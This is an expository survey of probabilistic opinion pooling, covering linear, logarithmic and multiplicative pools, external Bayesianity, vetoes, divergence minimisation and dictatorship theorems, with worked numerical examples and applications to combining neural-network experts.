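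External Bayesianity also covers uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light that makes A more likely but not certain. Philosophers model this with Jeffrey conditioning, which changes the probabilities of some events but keeps the relative probabilities within each event the same. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proved for discrete distributions that a pool is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with such updates, provided we describe the evidence by how much it multiplies the odds. If we describe it by the resulting probability instead, a logarithmic pool may not commute with the update. If both experts in the example move A to 0.8, their logarithmic pool gives A about 0.815, whereas pooling first and then moving A to 0.8 gives 0.8.

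### Which other rules pass the test

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved a converse. Under certain regularity conditions, logarithmic pools are the only externally Bayesian pooling functions. The main condition is the likelihood principle, which requires that

P(y) = c · h(P₁(y), …, Pₙ(y))

with one function h for all outcomes and profiles, while the constant c may depend on the profile. Apart from rescaling, the pooled probability of y may thus depend only on the experts' probabilities for y.

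Two years later, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all externally Bayesian pools and gave conditions under which the result is a geometric average. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, set out what follows if h may differ from one outcome to another. The pool must then have the form

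P(y) = c · g(y) · P₁(y)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(y)^wₙ

where g is a fixed positive function and the weights sum to one but need not all be positive. The theorem as they state it also requires that the possibilities divide into at least four parts that matter, one more than the running example has. (The proof that logarithmic pools pass the test needs no such condition.)

In practice, an engineer introduces the factor g by adding a fixed bonus to the averaged logit of some outcome, which multiplies its probability by a constant before rescaling. Updating and pooling still commute, but when all experts agree on a distribution, the pool no longer returns it. Koliander and colleagues therefore list unanimity preservation as the condition that removes g.

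Koliander and colleagues note that the theorem excludes negative weights when the experts' distributions are over continuous quantities, but allows them when the outcomes are discrete. Weights of 2 and −1 give a pool proportional to P₁(y)²/P₂(y), which is externally Bayesian, preserves unanimity and satisfies the likelihood principle. In the example, it gives A a probability of 0.92, far above what either expert assigns, and raising expert 2's probability for A would lower the pool's. To exclude this rule from a classifier, a designer has to require separately that no expert's support for an outcome count against it.

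If we drop the likelihood principle, the weights may depend on the profile. According to Dietrich and List, they only have to be the same for any two profiles that a shared update can turn into each other. Such an update multiplies both experts' probabilities for an outcome by the same likelihood, so after renormalization all the ratios P₁(y)/P₂(y) change by the same factor. A rule could therefore use equal weights if the largest ratio is less than ten times the smallest and favor expert 1 otherwise, as it would in the example, where the ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6. This rule would still be externally Bayesian as long as the evidence doesn't rule out any outcome.

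By contrast, the order of pooling and updating matters under a rule that gives more weight to the more confident expert. Suppose the weights are proportional to each expert's highest probability. They are equal at first, since both experts' highest probability is 0.6, but ruling out C raises these probabilities to 0.667 and 0.75, so the weights become unequal. Updating the experts and then pooling them gives A a probability of 0.436, while pooling first and then updating gives it 0.449.

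Dietrich and List describe the additional axioms that single out fixed weights as technical and "arguably not independently compelling", and conclude that geometric pooling still lacks a fully compelling characterization. Faria and Smith likewise call the likelihood principle strong and rather arbitrary. Other works omit these conditions. Balsubramani, for instance, describes logarithmic pooling as the only externally Bayesian way to pool. A designer who wants external Bayesianity can get it with logarithmic pooling, which is a simple rule, but the theorems don't show that the designer must choose this rule.

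### A gate that sets the exponents

When a softmax gate supplies the exponents gᵢ(x), they sum to one, so for a fixed input the system is a logarithmic pool. If each exponent comes from its own gate and their total is unconstrained, the system is not externally Bayesian. Hinton's original product, where every exponent is one, is not externally Bayesian either.

The gate of a logarithmic pool must also keep its weights fixed when shared evidence about the outcome arrives, whereas a mixture's gate must update them. If a logarithmic pool changed its weights to the responsibilities, 0.69 and 0.31, after evidence ruled out C, its probability for A would rise from 0.45 to 0.54, and A would become more likely than B. An engineer who replaces averaging with multiplication must therefore also change how the gate responds to evidence.

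The difficulty is that a gate is meant to respond to information. If the new evidence becomes part of the gate's input, the exponents may change, so the system may then use a different pooling function. Lindley raised the corresponding objection for human groups in 1985, arguing that it seems perverse to fix the weights in advance when later evidence may show who the better forecasters are.

Faria and Smith respond with pools for several variables whose causal order the experts agree on. The weights for a later variable may depend on the values of earlier ones, and pooling has to commute with updating only for evidence that leaves the agreed structure intact. A gated product is such a pool if the input is the earlier variable and the outcome is the later one. The gate may set the exponents to any values based on the input, but evidence about the outcome must not change them. The system must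 therefore keep information about the input separate from information about the outcome. This is hard in a language model, because each word is first an outcome and then part of the next input.

### Merging outcomes

Logarithmic pools lack the marginalization property, so merging outcomes before pooling can change their combined probability. If we merge A and B first, expert 1 gives the merged outcome 0.9 and expert 2 gives it 0.4. The geometric average is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 for the merged outcome and √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.245 for C, and rescaling gives the merged outcome 0.71. If we pool first, A gets 0.31 and B gets 0.38, which add up to 0.69.

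The gap always has this sign, because for any two experts with equal weights

√((a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)) ≥ √(a₁a₂) + √(b₁b₂)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are expert i's probabilities for the two outcomes. The two sides are equal only if the experts agree on the ratio of A to B, and Hölder's inequality extends the result to other weights and more experts. A geometric average penalizes outcomes on which experts disagree, and merging A and B hides their disagreement about which of the two will happen.

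The effect can be large. Suppose two image classifiers each assign probability 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", so their pool does too. Now split "cat" into Siamese and Persian. One classifier assigns these breeds 0.45 and 0.05, and the other assigns them 0.05 and 0.45. Each breed then has a geometric average of 0.15, and after rescaling, the two breeds together have probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The pool now favors "dog", although each classifier still assigns cats a total of 0.5. An engineer can therefore shift a logarithmic pool's predictions by splitting some labels more finely than others, which is not possible with a linear pool.

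### The veto

In a logarithmic pool, any expert with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, no matter how small the weight is or what probabilities the other experts give.

The rule treats an exact zero very differently from a tiny probability. With a weight of 0.1, an expert that gives an outcome one chance in a million contributes a factor of 0.000001^0.1, or about 0.25. One chance in a trillion contributes about 0.06, but a zero from one expert removes the outcome from the whole product, whatever probabilities the other experts give it. Experts that end in a softmax can produce a zero through rounding, or because a programmer has blocked an output by setting its logit to minus infinity.

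If one expert is certain of A and another is certain of B, together they veto every outcome and the rule is undefined. *Every pooling rule has its world* notes that software that reports one half in this case is applying a convention, not the rule. Allard, Comunian and Renard suggest in their survey keeping all probabilities between, say, 0.001 and 0.999. This keeps the rule defined, but it also weakens a justified veto to a penalty. They also note that vetoes are convenient in geology, where they help a model reproduce the order in which layers of sediment formed.

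Genest and Zidek's 1986 survey treated the veto as a weakness. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* presents it more favorably, as a guarantee that every member of a group can block outcomes it absolutely detests. That argument treats probabilities as something like preferences. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the veto for beliefs. In their setting, all experts start from the same prior. Each privately learns a true event, updates on it, and announces its whole distribution.

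Two experts share a uniform prior over A, B and C. Expert 1 learns that C is false and moves to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Expert 2 learns that A is false and moves to (0, 0.5, 0.5). Together, they know that the answer is B. The logarithmic pool gives B a probability of one, while the equally weighted linear pool gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which leaves positive probability on two outcomes that an expert has ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart prove that when experts share a prior and each rules out some outcomes, logarithmic pooling always gives the prior conditioned on everything they know, with any non-zero weights that sum to one. The pool assigns zero to every outcome that some expert has ruled out. Among the remaining outcomes, each expert's probabilities are still proportional to the prior, so their weighted geometric average is too.

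The defense depends on the zeros being correct. A network trained on no examples of some class may give it almost no probability for that reason alone, and the product treats this low probability as if it were based on evidence. The result also does not extend to private evidence that only shifts probabilities, where the choice of exponents matters a great deal.

### What each rule minimizes

Another way to justify a pool is to look for the distribution closest to all the experts at once. This requires a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

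KL(q || p) = the sum of q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] over all outcomes y

KL(q || p) is the average amount by which q's log probability for the actual outcome exceeds p's when outcomes follow q. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With q = (0.5, 0.5) and p = (0.9, 0.1), KL(q || p) is 0.51 but KL(p || q) is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If q gives some probability to an outcome that p excludes, KL(q || p) is infinite.

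The linear pool minimizes the weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ || q) over all distributions q. To see why, write m for the linear pool. The sum splits into

w₁KL(P₁ || m) + … + wₙKL(Pₙ || m) + KL(m || q)

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes when q = m.

The logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted sum with the arguments reversed, KL(q || Pᵢ). Let G be the logarithmic pool and Z the sum over outcomes of the geometric averages before rescaling. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum equals

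KL(q || G) − log Z

which is smallest when q = G. In the example Z is about 0.79, so the minimum is −log 0.79 ≈ 0.236.

| Combined distribution q | Average of KL(Pᵢ \|\| q) | Average of KL(q \|\| Pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.198 | 0.250 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| Expert 1 alone | 0.448 | 0.448 |

The direction of the KL divergence explains how each pool handles zero probabilities. KL(Pᵢ || q) is infinite if q excludes an outcome that expert i considers possible, so the linear pool keeps every outcome that any expert with positive weight considers possible. KL(q || Pᵢ) is infinite if q allows an outcome that expert i excludes, so any expert with positive weight can veto an outcome in the logarithmic pool.

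The minimum, −log Z, is also a useful measure of disagreement among the experts. It is zero only if all experts with positive weight agree. Balsubramani takes arithmetic and geometric averages of language models' next-word predictions, compares their sums before rescaling, and uses the gap to separate, without labeled data, groups of prompts that lead to similar predictions from groups that do not.

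Minimizing a divergence is a limited justification for either pool, because it only replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a divergence. Koliander and colleagues also show that the linear pool minimizes the weighted sum of squared differences between distributions, so the same rule can be optimal by quite different standards.

### The family of generalized means

Both pools belong to a family with one parameter, r. For r other than zero, its members are

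P(y) = c · [w₁P₁(y)^r + … + wₙPₙ(y)^r]^(1/r)

Setting r = 1 gives the linear pool, and the limit as r approaches zero is the logarithmic pool. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the family to combine language models and show that each member minimizes a weighted sum of α-divergences,

D(q || p) = [1 − the sum of q(y)^α p(y)^(1 − α) over all outcomes y] / [α(1 − α)]

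with α = 1 − r. The two Kullback–Leibler divergences are the limits as α approaches one and zero. For the example, the family gives the following results.

| r | Mean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0 | Geometric (logarithmic pool) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Arithmetic (linear pool) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Quadratic | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
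| +∞ | Maximum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

As r grows, the compromise B loses probability to the outcomes that one expert strongly favors. An expert can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability only when r ≤ 0. For any positive r, an outcome that has support from at least one expert keeps some probability, possibly very little. All members of the family preserve unanimity and satisfy the likelihood principle. By the theorems that Koliander and colleagues collect, only r = 1 of them has the marginalization property and only r = 0 is externally Bayesian, dictatorships aside.

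Razafindralambo, Sun and their colleagues give a reason to keep r in the range from 0 to 1. They prove that, with equal weights, the pool's log probability for every outcome is then at least the average of the experts' log probabilities. For r ≥ 0, the generalized mean is at least the geometric mean, whose logarithm is that average. For r ≤ 1, the generalized means add up to at most one over all outcomes, so rescaling them to sum to one never lowers them.

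The guarantee fails outside the interval. When r is above 1, it can fail where the experts agree. For example, the quadratic mean gives B only 0.26, although both experts give it 0.30. When r is negative, it can fail where they disagree. The minimum rule gives A 0.20, below the experts' geometric average of 0.245.

The pools at the two ends of the interval differ in how much their log probability exceeds the experts' average. The logarithmic pool gains −log Z, or 0.236 in the example, whichever outcome occurs. The linear pool gains 0.357 if A or C occurs and nothing if B does. A single good expert may still do better than either pool.

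## When to average experts and when to multiply them

Hinton's original product of experts, in which every exponent is one, is a multiplicative pool, not strictly a logarithmic one. The difference matters even when the experts agree. If two experts both start from a probability of 0.5 for some event and both move to 0.9, every logarithmic pool returns 0.9, while the product returns 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988.

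Either answer can be right, depending on whether the experts saw the same evidence. Each expert's odds have moved from 1:1 to 9:1, so each has seen evidence that is nine times as probable if the event happens as if it does not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the event happens, the factors multiply to odds of 81:1, a probability of 0.988. If both experts saw the same evidence, the average, 0.9, is correct, because multiplying would count that evidence twice. The profile is (0.9, 0.9) in both cases, so the experts' probabilities alone cannot determine which rule to use.

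Experts with separate evidence may still not be independent in the sense the product requires. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers two experts who predict tomorrow's toss of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand. An expert who sees the coin land heads today moves from 1/2 to 2/3. If both experts saw the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different tosses and both were heads, it is 3/4. The product gives 4/5, which is too high in both cases. If tomorrow's toss lands heads, the coin probably favors heads, but its exact bias is still unknown. One head today therefore makes a second head today more likely, and the second is weaker evidence than the first.

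### Evidence that only one expert has

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that all experts share. Dietrich and List propose a counterpart for private evidence, individualwise Bayesianity: if one expert learns something, updating that expert and then pooling must give the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool. Write P(· | L) for the distribution P after an update on evidence with likelihood function L. For every expert i, the condition is

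F(P₁, …, Pᵢ(· | L), …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(· | L)

Suppose expert 1 in the example with outcomes A, B and C learns something twice as probable under A as under B or C. The plain product gives A a probability of 0.44 whether we update expert 1 before pooling or update the pooled distribution afterwards. The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives A 0.47 if we pool first but 0.39 if expert 1 updates first, because the exponent of one half then shrinks the factor of two to √2.

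Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that meet the condition when all probabilities are positive. That they do meet it is easy to see, since multiplying Pᵢ by L multiplies the whole product by L. For the converse, take any rule that satisfies the condition and let P₀ be its output when every expert holds the uniform distribution. A uniform expert who learns evidence with likelihood L(y) = P₁(y) ends up with exactly the distribution P₁. So if expert 1 switches from the uniform distribution to P₁, the pool must change from P₀ to c · P₀(y)P₁(y). Switching expert 2 to P₂ multiplies the result by P₂(y), and after n such steps the pool is

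P(y) = c · P₀(y)P₁(y) · … · Pₙ(y)

This is the multiplicative pool with calibrating distribution P₀.

A pooling rule should not preserve unanimity when each expert has private evidence. If such evidence raised every member of a climate panel from a low prior to 0.9, the panel's pooled probability should be above 0.9.

### Dividing out the shared prior

The proof leaves P₀ open. Dietrich and List fix it by asking what the pool should return when nobody has learned anything. If all experts start from a shared prior p and have no private evidence, the group should hold p as well. The product of n copies of p is pⁿ, so the calibrating distribution has to cancel all but one of them:

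P₀(y) = c / p(y)^(n − 1)

Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.1, and two diagnostic models with independent evidence each give a probability of 0.5. Each model's evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. The combined odds are (1/9) × 9 × 9 = 9, so the correct probability is 0.9. The plain product gives 0.5 because it counts the rarity of the disease twice. If neither model had any evidence, both would report 0.1, and the plain product would give about 0.012. The plain product uses a uniform calibrating distribution, which is right only if the shared prior is also uniform. Two classifiers trained on data with the same unequal class frequencies both have those frequencies built into their predictions, so an engineer who multiplies the predictions has to divide by those frequencies once.

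If the experts start from different priors p₁, …, pₙ, the group needs its own prior. Dietrich and List suggest the equally weighted logarithmic pool of the individual priors, reasoning that these reflect different readings of the same background information. The resulting rule averages the priors geometrically and multiplies in each expert's private evidence at full weight. It has no free parameters, but using it requires knowing each expert's prior.

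No single pooling rule can handle both shared and private evidence. Dietrich proves this in *A theory of Bayesian groups* for any evidence that a likelihood function can describe. To see the conflict, suppose all n experts update on evidence with the same likelihood L. The pooled probabilities must be multiplied by L if the experts all saw the same piece of evidence, but by Lⁿ if each saw a separate private piece. The experts' updated distributions are identical in both cases, so no function of those distributions can give both answers.

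The conflict disappears when evidence only excludes outcomes, because Lⁿ then equals L. Dietrich shows that a weighted geometric rule with any positive exponents works in this case. But much evidence does not have this form. In Dietrich's example, a group that assigns probabilities only to kinds of weather hears a forecast of rain on the radio. The forecast is not a kind of weather, and it excludes none. The same is usually true of classifiers, whose outcomes are labels and whose evidence is pixels and training examples.

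### Matching a full Bayesian update

The supra-Bayesian approach requires a probability for every profile the experts might report, and these probabilities are rarely available. In the setting that Baccelli and Stewart use to defend the veto, a simple pool gives the same answer without them. They assume that the experts share a prior and that each expert's evidence comes from a list of alternatives known to all. Others can then infer an expert's evidence from the announced distribution, because the outcomes that keep a positive probability are exactly those the evidence did not rule out. The logarithmic pool therefore always equals the full Bayesian answer, while a linear pool with positive weights does so only if all experts learned the same event.

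A logarithmic pool can give an event a probability outside the range of the experts' opinions. In an example with four equally likely outcomes, expert 1 learns that the fourth is false, and expert 2 learns that either the first or the fourth is true. For the event "first or third", expert 1 reports 2/3 and expert 2 reports 1/2. Together they know that the first outcome is true, and the logarithmic pool gives the event probability one, while a linear pool could give it at most 2/3. The logarithmic pool is also stable, meaning that it does not change if the experts hear one another's reports, update on them and pool again.

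Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, think this gives the logarithmic pool only limited support. The harmonic mean passes the same test, because it too stays proportional to the prior on the outcomes that nobody has excluded. So does every generalized mean with r ≤ 0, since all of them let any expert veto an outcome. Baccelli and Stewart's uniqueness result covers only profiles that arise from a common prior in the way described, and on those profiles all these rules give the same pooled distribution.

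The argument also weakens when the priors differ. The logarithmic pool then returns the pool of the two priors, updated on the combined evidence. Someone who wants to learn from a colleague's evidence may not want to adopt half of the colleague's prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a rule that avoids this by conditioning only on which outcomes the colleague has excluded. They also object that if a colleague must report a probability for every outcome, and this report reveals the evidence, it would be easier to ask for the evidence.

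That last objection is weaker for neural networks, which can output a whole distribution with almost no extra computation but cannot list the evidence behind it. The lack of zeros is a greater obstacle, because a network that ends in a softmax normally gives every outcome a nonzero probability.

### Averaging and adding data

Pettigrew and Weisberg also examine evidence that shifts probabilities without ruling out any possibility. Two people share a uniform prior over the bias of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, so together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. The linear pool has two peaks, near 0.3 and 0.7, and gives little probability to values near 0.5, which the combined data favor. The logarithmic pool has one peak, at 0.5, but is too wide because it equals the opinion of someone who has seen only 50 heads in 100 tosses.

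If a coin lands heads with probability b, the likelihood of k heads in m tosses is b^k (1 − b)^(m − k). Multiplying two such likelihoods adds their counts, and raising the product to the power α multiplies those totals by α. The combined data therefore gets half its weight when α is one half and its full weight when α is one.

Pooling with exponents of one keeps all the evidence, but this is risky if the same people pool more than once. Suppose two people each toss a coin once, pool, then toss and pool again. The first person sees heads and then tails, and the second sees tails twice. After the first exchange both already hold both results, so the second exchange counts those results again. They end up with the beliefs they would hold after seeing two heads in six tosses, when they actually saw one in four. With exponents of one half the proportion stays correct, although the data still count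 for less than they should.

This finding led Pettigrew and Weisberg to amend a different argument for geometric pooling, which rests on computer simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's version, 50 agents repeatedly toss a coin in private, update, and pool geometrically with the agents whose opinions are close enough to their own. Groups did best when their members departed from Bayes' rule by giving a large bonus to the hypothesis that best explained their latest toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that pooling among 50 agents reduces the weight of each agent's data to a fiftieth, and the bonus partly makes up for the loss. With five agents, the best bonus was zero. They propose that agents keep to Bayes' rule but count each private toss 50 times before everyone pools, which is on average at least as accurate as any other procedure.

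Their amendment amounts to multiplicative pooling with the prior divided out. Counting private evidence n times turns expert i's distribution into p · Lᵢⁿ before rescaling. Raising each of these to the power 1/n and multiplying them gives

p · L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ

which contains the prior once and each piece of evidence once. Everyone then takes this result as the new prior, so later rounds do not count the old evidence again.

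### The order in which peers are consulted

A newer argument for multiplying concerns how people update their other opinions after pooling. In an example from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025), someone who gives candidate X a 40% chance of winning reads an equally well-informed columnist who says 80%. Linear pooling gives 60%, while the plain product gives 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. The reader then adjusts their other opinions to fit by Jeffrey conditioning. Later, they read a second columnist, who gives another candidate, Y, a 60% chance. The order in which they read the two columns should not affect their final opinions.

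Suppose the reader initially gives the four combinations (both win, only X, only Y, neither) probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Rule | Order of columns | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | X first | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| Plain product | Y first | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| Linear pool | X first | 0.603 | 0.592 |
| Linear pool | Y first | 0.610 | 0.627 |

Under the product, the first column multiplies the combinations in which X wins by 0.8 and the others by 0.2. The second column multiplies the combinations in which Y wins by 0.6 and the others by 0.4. The result is the same in either order.

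Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the product is the only rule that guarantees this, given four further conditions. The result must rise with one person's probability when the other's is fixed at one half, and it must change continuously. Two opinions of one half must combine to one half, and swapping the two people's probabilities must not change the result.

The last condition, symmetry, fixes the exponent. A rule that multiplies the reader's odds by the columnist's odds raised to the power 0.5 is also independent of the order, and it meets every condition except symmetry. Pettigrew and Weisberg limit their argument to equally competent and equally informed people, and they expect a weighted version of the product to suit some other cases. But equally informed people may still share information. If both columnists and the reader rely on the same poll, the product counts it three times,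 whichever column the reader takes first. So the argument gives a good reason to combine opinions by multiplying odds, and a weaker one for an exponent of exactly one.

### Exponents between the extremes

Neyman's generalized logarithmic pool covers the whole range. It starts from a prior p and adds a weighted sum of the experts' departures from it:

log P(y) = log p(y) + w₁[log P₁(y) − log p(y)] + … + wₙ[log Pₙ(y) − log p(y)] + constant

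If the weights sum to one, the prior cancels and the rule is the ordinary logarithmic pool. If every weight is one, it is the multiplicative pool with the shared prior divided out. In the coin example with two different tosses, weights of about 0.79 give the correct answer whichever way the tosses land.

Neyman proves that a rule of this form is the best possible under the following conditions. The question has a yes-or-no answer with a prior of 0.5. Each expert receives a numerical signal, and the signals jointly follow a normal distribution with means μ₁, …, μₙ if the answer is yes and −μ₁, …, −μₙ if it is no. Their variances and correlations are the same in both cases. The weights then depend only on the means, variances and correlations. For n equally good experts whose signals all have the same correlation r with one another, Neyman's formula reduces to

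w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Exponent for each of two experts | Pool of 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.988 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.971 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.949 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.925 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.900 |

As the number of experts grows, the sum of their exponents approaches 1/r, so at a correlation r of 0.5, a very large group provides no more evidence than two independent experts. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts by giving each of n forecasters a weight of 2/n. Those weights sum to two, which in this model corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 when the group is large.

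Experts of unequal quality can need exponents outside this range. Suppose expert 2's signal is half as strong as expert 1's, relative to its noise. At a correlation of 0.5, the best exponents are exactly one and zero, so the better expert becomes a dictator. At higher correlations, the weaker expert's exponent is negative because its report is then more useful as a sign of their shared error than as evidence about the answer.

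A similar result holds for numerical estimates. The generalized linear pool adds weighted departures from the prior estimate, without logarithms. It is optimal if the unknown quantity is a sum of independent, normally distributed pieces, and each expert knows some of the pieces and reports the expected total. Suppose there are three pieces with mean zero and equal variance, and expert 1 knows the first two while expert 2 knows the last two. The best weights are 2/3 each, which counts the shared piece 4/3 times and each private piece 2/3 times. Since each expert reports a single number, no weights can separate the pieces. The result does not carry over directly to probabilities, because the total can exceed one. With a prior of 0.5 and weights of one, two reports of 0.9 would give 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3.

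### Experts that share training data

Hinton trained the experts together, which makes fixed exponents fairly harmless. Raising a distribution to a power and rescaling it gives another distribution, so an expert whose knowledge overlaps with the others' can learn to make flatter predictions. The exponents matter more when combining models that were each trained to predict well on their own.

Such models seldom have independent evidence, because their training data usually overlap and they often receive the same input. Two classifiers given the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake even if they have no training examples in common. A model given an X-ray and another given a blood test share less evidence, so their exponents should usually be closer to one.

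Dietrich and List note that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is right when only some of the experts share a piece of information. Even with two experts, a partial overlap causes trouble. Suppose both models learned from a common dataset and each also learned from a private one. Exponents of one count the private data correctly but the common data twice, and any smaller exponents undercount the private data. If the engineer also has a model S trained only on the common data, S can take the place of the shared prior:

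P(y) = c · P₁(y)P₂(y) / S(y)

For two models fine-tuned from the same base model, S is the base model, so the calculation adds the two models' logits and subtracts the base model's. This would be exact if fine-tuning were Bayesian updating and the private datasets were independent given the outcome. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so the exponents still need testing.

The exponents in a logarithmic pool have to be learned from examples with known answers, because the experts' predictions alone do not show whether agreement comes from shared or separate evidence. For a yes-or-no question with a prior of 0.5, the pool's log-odds are the sum of the experts' log-odds weighted by these exponents, so an engineer can fit them by logistic regression. The examples should be ones that no expert trained on, since models tend to be overconfident on their own training data. A fitted exponent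 also corrects for poor calibration. If an expert's log-odds are always twice as large as they should be, the fit will halve its exponent, so a small exponent does not prove that the expert shares evidence with the others.

Some methods choose exponents without using known answers. Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, finds them by optimization. The method pools geometrically within regions of the outcome space and linearly across them. Within each region the exponents, including one for the prior, sum to one. The optimization can therefore set each source's relative weight, but if two experts both give a probability of 0.9, the pooled probability can never exceed 0.9, even if their evidence was independent.

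Learned exponents are specific to the set of experts they were fitted with. If the engineer adds an exact copy of one model, the exponents of the copy and the original should add up to the exponent the original had alone. Adding a model that only resembles the others requires a smaller adjustment of the same kind, so the engineer has to fit all the exponents again.

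## Top-one routing as dictatorship

For any one input, a top-one router returns the distribution of a single expert and ignores the others, so it acts as a dictatorship. A dictatorship has both the marginalization property and external Bayesianity, because merging outcomes or updating on evidence changes the dictator's distribution in the same way before or after pooling. Of these two properties, linear pools have only the first and logarithmic pools only the second.

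### The conflict between two properties

Genest proved in *A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* (1984) that, with at least three outcomes, dictatorships are the only pooling functions that have both the marginalization property and external Bayesianity. Genest found both axioms intuitively appealing but considered dictatorship generally unacceptable, since it ignores every opinion but one.

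The proof has two steps. The first is to show that the pool must be linear. The marginalization property is not enough for this, even in its equivalent form as eventwise independence. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, describes rules with negative weights that satisfy it, and with three outcomes one of them is

P(y) = (1 − P₁(y)) / 2

If expert 1 assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to A, B and C, this rule returns 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, which reverses the expert's ranking.

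External Bayesianity excludes such rules. Suppose every expert gives C probability zero. Learning that C is false then changes no expert's distribution, so it must not change the pool. The pool gives C probability zero after the update, so it must have done so before. (The contrarian rule above gives C probability one half.) An eventwise independent pool that gives an outcome probability zero whenever all experts do is linear, by a version of the theorem of Aczél and Wagner and of McConway that assumes this condition instead of unanimity preservation.

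The second step is to show that one expert has all the weight. For two experts, this follows from the formula for the discrepancy between pooling first and updating first, which is zero for every profile only if one weight is zero. With more experts, let all of them except expert 1 share one distribution. They then act as a single expert, so expert 1's weight must be zero or one. The same argument applies to every expert, and the weights sum to one, so exactly one expert has a weight of one.

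The first step relied on evidence that excludes an outcome. If evidence can only make outcomes more or less likely, a rule that assigns probability 1 to A whatever the experts' distributions also has both properties, so we need unanimity preservation to rule it out. This exception disappears for continuous quantities, because no single value can have positive probability. Koliander and colleagues prove the theorem for that case by showing that any rule with both properties would have to be both an average and a weighted product.

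### Other conditions and coarser probabilities

Koliander and colleagues propose another condition on updating that dictatorships are the only linear pools to satisfy. The condition, generalized Bayesianity, is a weaker form of individualwise Bayesianity. Each expert may receive different evidence, and updating the experts before pooling must give the same result as pooling first and then updating on some combination of their likelihood functions. The group may combine these functions in any way that does not depend on the experts' opinions. Logarithmic and multiplicative pools both satisfy the condition.

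Suppose two equally weighted experts give an event probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3, and both then receive evidence that is twice as probable if the event happens. The odds implied by their average probability rise from 1.4 to 2.75, a factor of about 1.96. If both experts had started at 1/2, the same evidence would have multiplied the odds by exactly 2. The effect of the evidence on the pool therefore depends on the experts' initial probabilities.

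The restriction to three or more outcomes matters because with only "rain" and "no rain" there is nothing to merge, so a logarithmic pool has both properties. It can combine probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.75 with no dictator and no conflict between pooling and updating. The conflict returns when the system must also distinguish light rain from heavy rain.

Dictatorship is even harder to avoid if probabilities can take only certain values. Wagner reports a theorem, proved with Shattuck, for probabilities restricted to a finite set such as the multiples of 0.1. With at least three outcomes, a rule that computes each outcome's pooled probability from the experts' probabilities for that outcome alone must be a dictatorship or return the same distribution every time. In the example with A, B and C, averaging gives A and C 0.35 each. Rounding both up makes the total 1.1, and rounding both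 down makes it 0.9. We could round one up and the other down, but the theorem implies that no such scheme works for every profile.

With very fine steps, the rounding errors are too small to matter for most purposes. The theorem is more serious for experts that output only a label, which amounts to allowing only the probabilities zero and one. When three experts choose three different labels, majority voting on each label separately fails in the same way as the median. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, find that for many lists of events, conditions that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments, which lack the intermediate values that averaging needs.

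### Independence preservation

The marginalization property also conflicts with independence preservation. Suppose expert i considers events X and Y independent and gives them probabilities xᵢ and yᵢ. For two experts, the linear pool's probability that both events happen exceeds the product of its separate probabilities by

w₁w₂(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)

With equal weights and the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the linear pool gives X and Y a joint probability of 0.41, which exceeds the product of their pooled probabilities, 0.25, by 0.16. The difference is zero only if the experts agree about X, agree about Y, or one of them has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983). Only linear pools satisfy both the marginalization property and unanimity preservation, and of these only dictatorships also preserve independence.

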